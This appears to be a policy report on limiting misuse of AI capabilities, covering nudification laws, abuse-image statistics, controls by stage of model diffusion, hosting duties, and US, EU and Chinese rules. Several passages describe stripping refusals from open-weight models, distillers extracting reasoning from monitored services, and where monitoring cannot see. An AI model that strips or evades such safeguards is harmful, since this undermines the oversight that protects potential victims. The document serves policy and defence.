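The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers a nudification tool if a reasonable person would think that someone had made or supplied it for creating fake intimate images. The offence would therefore normally cover an app advertised for undressing classmates but not a general photo editor. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. The Home Office issued guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on October 15, so enforcement had barely begun by the end of the year.

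Under both offences, a hosting company is exempt from liability if it did not know what it was storing and removes the tool promptly once it finds out. Once the police or a charity has warned the host, it must therefore remove the file or risk prosecution. The offences also apply to British nationals and companies abroad, but a foreign operator who never visits Britain faces a much lower risk of prosecution.

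### What platforms have to remove

The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. As Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the law criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent. A year after the signing, platforms became legally required to remove such images. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) says this requirement applies broadly to websites, apps and services where users post content.

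A platform has 48 hours after receiving a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and can seek $53,088 for each violation, so a platform that ignored 1,000 requests could owe about $53 million. Eight days before the compliance deadline, the FTC sent major platforms a reminder, according to the National Law Review. It also opened a website for complaints, and its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to be ready to show that they comply.

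The Act doesn't cover images that their makers keep private, and it doesn't ban the tools. Victims have to learn that an image exists before they can ask for its removal, and a whole school can see it in the 48 hours that platforms have to take it down.

Platforms can use hash matching to find known images without waiting for a request. They compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded file and can block the upload if its hash matches that of an image on a list of illegal material. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that the British regulator Ofcom extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, in November 2026. But the method works much better against the recirculation of old images than against new ones, because a generator can produce a new image every few seconds and none of them is on any list until someone has found and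 reported it.

### Apps, search results and payments

Many people who make fake nude images use a website or phone app that runs a model for them, rather than installing one themselves. Such a business needs advertising, a place in search results and a way to take money, so advertising companies, search engines and payment companies can each refuse to serve it.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress people in photographs. Google and Apple then removed dozens of them. In 2024 Google had reported that changes to its search ranking cut exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for fakes of a named person. Google's figure measures what searchers saw, not how many images existed.

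Payment firms can put pressure on sites that no regulator has reached. Civitai lost its card processor over adult content in the same month it banned models of real people. The IWF has found subscription sites that sell access to image models of children, some based on known victims. Payment firms could cut off these sites too, although the operators could take cryptocurrency instead.

Perhaps the clearest evidence that convenience matters comes from Grok, a closed model. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. Its definition included people in swimwear, so many of the images were probably legal. Anyone with a suitable computer had already been able to make such images privately for more than three years, but Grok let people make them without any set-up and in front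 of a large audience. X then restricted the feature to paying subscribers, according to techUK's *Grok nudification and addressing online harms to women and girls*.

### Lawsuits, closures and displacement

In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. Blocking access from California achieves much less than closing a site, because the operator keeps its other customers and Californians can hide their location.

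In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind a group of nudification apps called CrushAI. Meta had been selling the company adverts, which repeatedly got past its checks. Alexios Mantzarlis, who researches online deception, had found that about 90% of the traffic to CrushAI's sites came from Facebook and Instagram, which made the business vulnerable to losing access to those platforms.

The publication Indicator, which Mantzarlis co-founded, then examined 85 nudification sites. It found that they had averaged 18.5 million visitors a month over the previous half-year and might be earning up to $36 million a year. The trade was therefore still large a year after the San Francisco case began. These figures can't show whether the case reduced traffic, because the City Attorney counted visits to 16 sites and Indicator counted visitors to a different, larger group.

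MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for fake celebrity pornography, stayed open despite years of complaints, but closed for good in May 2025 because a company it relied on withdrew its service. Civitai's ban was less effective. By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. They could do this because the models were ordinary files that people had saved before the ban.

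Sites may also become easier to replace. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the IWF warns that AI coding tools could help offenders with little technical knowledge to build websites and keep them running. If offenders can rebuild a closed site in an afternoon, each closure will keep it offline for less time.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The IWF began monitoring AI-made abuse material in early 2023, and its counts are the most widely quoted evidence on how the problem is changing.

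| Period | Reports with realistic AI material | AI still images | AI videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,440 |
| January to June 2026 | no figure | 6,310 | no figure |

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that analysts identified 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. That implies about 7,040 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, because The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports only 13 videos that year. If the IWF counted in the same way both years, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos multiplied.

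The headline figure from October 2026, 40% more images in six months than in all of 2025, therefore compares 2026 with a low year. The six-month total was still below the total for 2024, but the same pace over a full year would give about 12,600 images, far more than any year in the table. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) notes that the new figures exclude videos, which had been growing fastest.

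The counts measure what analysts found and recognised, not how much people made. One person can generate thousands of images in a day, so a single discovery can change a year's total. Images that stay on a home computer are never counted. In 2024 the IWF found 99% of its AI material on the open web, according to Computing's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images on internet reaching “tipping point”*. If enforcement drove offenders from public sites into private groups, the count could fall even if production did not.

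Analysts are also finding it harder to tell which images are synthetic. They look for obvious mistakes, among other signs, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). The IWF says that by 2025 the polished look that once gave AI images away was no longer a reliable sign. AI images made up 1% of the abuse images it acted on that year, but the true share may be higher. As generators improve, the recorded share could fall even while the true share rises.

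In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports involving images that the child believed to be fake. It received 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, which notes that people may have made some of the images with ordinary editing software. The number of reports may have risen partly because more children had heard of the service.

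None of these figures can yet show whether the new laws work. Britain's ban on nudification tools took effect two days before the half-year ended, and American platforms' removal duty had applied for only six weeks. Even a full year's count would not show how many images people would have made without the laws.

### When one use is too many

Laws and companies have made abuse imagery harder to find, less convenient to make and less profitable to sell. Apart from the bans on tools, most of their measures take effect after someone has made or shared an image. These measures still help a great deal, because the harm comes from a very large number of separate acts. A control that prevents nine out of ten fake images spares roughly nine-tenths of the victims.

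The arithmetic is different for a capability that could cause a catastrophe in a single use, such as designing a pandemic virus. Suppose that 200 people a year try to use it, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A control that stops nine attempts in ten leaves 20 attempts a year and cuts the chance of at least one success that year to about 18%. But over five years there are 100 attempts, and the chance rises to about 63%.

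Even this assumes that the control stops dangerous people as often as anyone else. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the app disappears from the store, but someone planning mass murder has far more reason to find a copy and hide it. A prison sentence is also a poor deterrent to someone who expects to die in the attack.

Of the measures in this section, the British offence of possessing an abuse-image generator would transfer best to other AI capabilities, because police can act before anyone uses the tool. A similar law could let them arrest someone for keeping a model adapted to design pathogens. They would still need a reason to search that person's computer, and they would have to find the model before its first use.

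## Which controls worked at which stage

Once a model's weights are public, any remaining leverage belongs less to its developer than to others, such as companies that rent out chips, sell DNA or fix software.

The table rates each control at each stage of diffusion. "Strong" means the control largely decided who could use a capability, "some" means it delayed or reduced use or harm, and "weak" means it made little difference. A dash means the control had nothing to act on. A question mark means the evidence is thin, either because it comes from one case, a forecast or an interested party, or because nobody has tried the control at that stage.

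| Control | 1. One developer | 2. Vetted users | 3. Public service | 4. A few uncontrolled holders | 5. Public weights, server needed | 6. Public weights, ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | strong? | strong? | strong? | weak? | none | none |
| Vetted access | – | strong? | some | none | none | none |
| Service monitoring | – | some? | some | none | none | none |
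| Hosting | – | – | – | weak | some? | some |
| Chips | some? | some? | some? | weak? | some? | none |
| Materials, if the task needs them | some? | some? | some? | some? | some? | some? |
| Liability and criminal law | some? | some? | some | weak? | weak? | some |
| Stronger defences | some? | some | some | some? | some | some? |

These ratings are judgements, and most rest on one or two cases. Weight security has question marks, and the fourth column is mostly guesswork, because a successful theft might never become public. Chip controls score "some" at the early stages only because they may delay rivals who want to train an equivalent model.

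How well vetted access limits the spread of a capability depends on whether the developer gives out the model's weights. Meta sent LLaMA's weights to vetted users, and the weights leaked. Anthropic let selected defenders use Mythos Preview but kept the weights.

A developer can still withdraw a public AI service from everyone at once. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June, the company disabled them for all customers worldwide. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time.

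Monitoring a service seems to work better against copying than earlier evidence suggested. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that its new measures had cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99%. This figure comes from the company itself, and it doesn't show how much the measures weakened the distillers' models.

### Four properties that explain the differences

| Case | Can people copy it? | Scarce input | Suppliers | Uses needed for serious harm |
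|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Yes | None | Hundreds of products | Many |
| Gene synthesis | The sequence, but not the DNA | DNA and laboratory skill | Dozens of DNA providers | One |
| LLaMA and gpt-oss | Yes | None for the smaller versions | A few developers | Depends on the task |
| Distillation | The answers, once collected | New answers from a better model | A handful of developers | Many |
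| Exploit-writing models | Yes | A server | A few developers, many server companies | Usually many, sometimes one |
| AI chips | No | The chips themselves | One main designer and one main manufacturer | Thousands of chips to train a leading model |
| Image generators | Yes | None | Anyone with a copy | Many |

**Ease of copying** determines how often a control can fail and still be useful. Chip controls can be useful despite heavy smuggling, because a smuggler who gets one shipment past customs gains only that shipment and has to take the same risk again for the next. Weight security has to succeed every time, because after a single leak everyone who wants the weights may eventually have a copy.

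Control over a **scarce input** is more useful when users have to keep coming back for it, because the supplier can refuse them each time. Someone distilling a developer's models needs fresh answers from each new model, so the developer can keep strengthening its defences. There are fewer chances to stop a criminal who runs GLM-5.3, because that takes only one server and thousands of companies will rent one out.

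The **number of suppliers** determines how easily a refused customer can go elsewhere. Suppose each supplier independently has a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous customer. A customer who tries three suppliers has a 27% chance of finding one that agrees (1 − 0.9³), and one who tries 40 has a more than 98% chance. This is why checks by DNA providers need to cover nearly the whole market, and why American encryption controls stopped working against buyers who were willing to look abroad.

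How reliable a control must be depends on whether it takes many uses of the capability to cause serious harm or only one. A control that fails one time in ten is well worth having against fake nude images, but may not be enough against a pandemic virus.

The properties also explain why two capabilities at the same stage can need different controls. An image generator and a model that gives good advice on virology might both run on a laptop. Police and platforms can deal with the images after people make them. Controlling a virus made with the other model's help would depend on DNA providers beforehand and on vaccines and hospitals afterwards.

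### How to judge a capability's stage

An official who wants to know which controls are left can work through four steps:

1. Find the least controlled copy of any model that does the task. Test open-weight models with their refusals removed and with good tools.
2. Find the cheapest hardware that runs it. Compress the model until it fails at the task, then go back one step.
3. List the skill and materials that users still need. Watch people attempt the task, because written tests can be misleading.
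4. Estimate the time to replication, or, if the weights are already public, the time until an equivalent runs on cheaper hardware.

The first two steps identify the stage, the third shows whether diffusion is partial or full, and the fourth shows how long the answer will stay true.

In a hypothetical example, the capability is working out the shape of a high-security key from a phone recording of the key turning in a lock. A well-known closed model can do this for 90% of locks but refuses to. An open-weight model with 120 billion parameters succeeds with only 5% as published, because it usually refuses too. Once testers remove its refusals and connect it to audio software, it succeeds with 60%. The open-weight model therefore determines the capability's stage, which is at least the fifth.

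This model takes up 240 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 60 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version still succeeds with half the locks, but the 2-bit version almost always fails. The cheapest way to use the model is to rent one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, at perhaps $3 an hour. It won't fit on a common laptop, so the capability has not reached the sixth stage.

The burglar then has to make the key. Suppose this takes a metal printer accurate to a few hundredths of a millimetre, which only 150 print shops in the country have. Suppose also that in a trial, 3 of 20 novices produce a working key within a week. The spread is irreversible because the weights are public, but it is only partial.

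For the last step, the official might start from how long small models have taken to catch up in general ability, which is a year or less. That is only a rough estimate for keys. If the estimate holds, the rented chip will stop mattering in about a year, but the printer will still matter.

Given these answers, checks at the print shops seem better than a campaign to remove the model from the internet. Most burglaries are separate acts, so a check that stops only half of them is still worthwhile. A few locks protect things whose loss would be catastrophic, such as a store of dangerous pathogens, and the owners should replace those locks without waiting for the print shops to start checking.

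The conclusion would change if every open-weight model had failed the test. The stage would then depend on the closed service, whose developer could still tighten access, and lock-makers would have until someone replicated the capability to prepare. If training a specialised model cost $2 million and that cost fell by two-thirds each year, a gang with $200,000 would have to wait about 2.1 years to afford it. An established open-weight developer might need only a few months, so the official should plan for the shorter time.

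### What monitoring can see

Proposals for controlling public weights often rely on somebody noticing misuse. Who can notice it depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who could notice misuse | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's service | The developer | Questions, answers, accounts and payments |
| Another company's hosted copy | The host | The same, if it keeps records and checks them |
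| A rented server | The cloud provider | The customer's name, payments and hours of use, but not normally the questions |
| The user's own server or home computer | Nobody outside | Nothing, unless police seize the machine |

Sites that host models for download can track uploads and downloads, but not what happens to a model afterwards. By 2025 the largest of them, Hugging Face, held more than two million public models, according to Gomes. Testing each one for an hour would take about 1,000 years of full-time work.

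Companies don't always know what they are running either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating how American businesses use Chinese models. Their joint report of November 20 found the use widespread but hard to track, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". An inventory of this kind would help a bank replace a model that turns out to be flawed, but it wouldn't help anyone find a criminal's copy.

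Investigators may also learn about a model from an attack that used it. The same committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The tool happened to leave a trail, but someone examining a finished exploit usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

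### Proposals for weights that are already public

**Duties on inference hosts.** An inference host runs public weights for paying customers. A government could require hosts to identify their customers, screen requests and ban anyone who misuses the service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. Screening tools are already available, including a small open-weight model from the French developer Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, as The Next Web reports.

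Hosts can stop people who want a cheap, ready-made service and can detect large-scale use, but they can't stop someone who rents an eight-chip server for about $58 an hour. Filters would also obstruct some defenders, as they did when Hugging Face investigated its own breach, so hosts would need a way to approve defenders quickly.

The Trump administration reportedly considered a blunter measure, an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). While a duty to screen gives hosts a reason to watch their customers, this liability would give them a reason to drop the models, and the customers would then move to foreign hosts or their own machines.

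**Duties on model repositories.** Repositories could remove copies of models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face has thousands of these copies, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. If repositories removed them, a novice would have to find a copy elsewhere or remove the refusals alone. The House committees estimated that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computation.

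For some models, removing altered versions would achieve nothing. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, The Next Web reports. Its ordinary version is therefore already as dangerous as an altered one, and removing that version too wouldn't recall the copies people have saved.

**Procurement bans.** Governments can refuse to buy products that use certain models. This protects their own systems from hidden flaws and from dependence on a foreign supplier. It also gives contractors a reason to avoid those models. But it does nothing to stop misuse by groups that don't depend on government contracts, such as ransomware gangs.

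**Distributor liability.** Courts could make companies pay for harm caused by models they distribute without adequate safeguards. Gomes points out that this covers commercial distributors but not non-commercial misuse.

A developer can keep a similar hold over large companies through its licence. Sharma reports that Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot uses this clause to earn money, but a developer could use one to make hosts check their customers. Individuals and foreign states can ignore such terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

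Incident reporting works at every stage and doesn't require anyone to find the model. If banks, hospitals and software makers report attacks quickly, others can repair the same weakness before attackers reach them. In July the White House started a clearinghouse for companies and the government to deal with AI-related software flaws. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel to communicate about incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). There is little public evidence yet on how well either works.

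For future releases, *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers publish weights only after showing that they can manage the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. The same researchers later suggested that developers might give some weights only to verified users. After LLaMA's leak, giving those users access through a monitored service looks safer than giving them the weights.

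Tiered rules can't affect published models, but Sharma argues that the developer's power lies in the next release. Anyone who depends on an open-weight model family will want its improved version, and the developer can still decide whether and how to provide it. For misuse, this power matters most until a public model is good enough for attackers' purposes, after which they no longer need the next release.

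Other developers can also undermine the rules. Özcan and colleagues report that, within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. The researchers therefore want shared standards, but none existed in late 2026.

### American, European and Chinese policy in late 2026

The US government exercised more control over closed models than over open ones. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest closed models, although a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. An article in Tech Policy Press objects to the exemption of open models from the White House's voluntary review. It agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues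 that their developers should still have duties to reduce risk.

Sharma writes that every restriction on Chinese models Congress had enacted by September applied to government purchases or systems, partly because a ban on downloading weights might be unlawful. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Zhou describes two proposals that would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies and "derivative models" that others have made from them.

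The Senate Armed Services Committee and the full House had passed separate versions of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The provision on derivatives closes an obvious gap, but to enforce it, officials would have to recognise a renamed model.

**European Union.** The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. It exempts many open releases from some of the paperwork, but not models it classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Z.ai's team used roughly 7 × 10²⁴ to pre-train GLM-5, which is below that threshold, though later training may have pushed its successors over it.

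The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers acknowledges that they can't easily monitor open models after release. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the code therefore emphasises pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users. Gomes points out that the rules also don't cover people who remove a model's refusals. People who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computation to count.

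A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company that loses money in a cyberattack would have to claim under another law.

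China's government encourages open models but also wants to control them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that it had not decided how to balance the two. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and sharing and security and "controllability".

In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Until final rules take effect, companies must register before transferring any of these technologies abroad or licensing them for foreign use. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by October 22, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

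Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that, according to China's commerce ministry, the country would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require licences to export technology that finds software flaws. It would grant licences for open-source releases almost automatically and exempt technology that is already public. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and online services.

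Under these rules, officials would usually learn of an open release without stopping it, much as American officials did with encryption source code after 2000. The ban on malicious-code technology could have more effect, but it is unclear whether it would cover a general model like GLM-5.3, which can write both exploits and ordinary code. Beijing could also make the automatic licences harder to get. According to AsiaOne, it had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

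China's proposal regulates transfers of weights but not online services. The US government's order to Anthropic restricted access to a closed service while open weights stayed available. China's target is better for preventing misuse, because a developer can still monitor or withdraw a service.

### Does restriction push use out of sight?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that restricting open models may reduce safety. Most countries can't train leading models, so public weights are one of their few ways to get advanced AI that they control. If governments cut off this supply without offering an alternative, people will still want the models and will turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and providers in countries with weaker rules. Activity that could be partly audited then moves to places where nobody can audit it.

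Gomes offers three kinds of evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models at home without monitoring. And 69% of the 302 cybersecurity leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

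This evidence shows that people get around rules, but not that the rules increase harm. The survey covered public AI tools that employers had prohibited, not open weights that a government had restricted. The smuggling case doesn't show how many buyers gave up or paid more. An article in Just Security similarly argues that if the United States shut down open-weight development, users would turn to Chinese models. That is plausible, since Chinese developers already publish the best open-weight models, but it concerns who supplies the models more than how much harm they do.

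The reply is that delay and friction still prevent some misuse. Whether they prevent enough depends on how much oversight a restriction sacrifices. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse a monitored service, which stops a fraction m of them. If a government closes the service, a fraction d of them move to copies that nobody monitors, and the rest give up. The closure reduces misuse only if

d < 1 − m

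If monitoring stops 60% of attempts, 400 succeed while the service is open. Closing the service reduces the number of successes if fewer than 400 people move, and increases it if more do. The calculation assumes that everyone who moves succeeds, so it favours Gomes's side.

The displacement argument is therefore strongest for well-monitored services. When people run weights on their own machines, m is zero, so there is no oversight for a restriction to reduce. Any friction that makes some misusers give up is then a gain, though the losses to honest users and defenders may outweigh it. The people who move may also be the most dangerous, in which case counting them understates the remaining harm.

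Activity that a control pushes elsewhere can remain visible. When users moved Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face, journalists soon found them. Distillers could also move, and Zhou reports that Anthropic wants other developers to adopt similar defences so that distillers don't turn to services with weaker ones. The risk of displacement is a reason to coordinate the defences rather than abandon them.

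Gomes accepts part of the reply, agreeing that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and objects mainly to restrictions that come without an alternative. Gomes would prefer to build safeguards into AI chips, so that anyone may have the weights but large-scale use leaves a record that inspectors can check.

Such chips would take years to replace those already in use, and governments could misuse them to watch or cut off lawful users. Gomes therefore wants several parties to approve any shutdown and independent bodies to audit it. A monitored service with subsidised access, which Gomes also discusses, could start sooner. It would monitor honest users and some careless misusers, but people determined to avoid oversight would still use the weights they had already downloaded.

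Nobody appears to have measured d or m for a dangerous use of a language model. Hosts could supply one of the two by having outside testers try to misuse their services and publishing how often the testers succeed. The other is harder to measure because a host can't see where a banned customer goes next.
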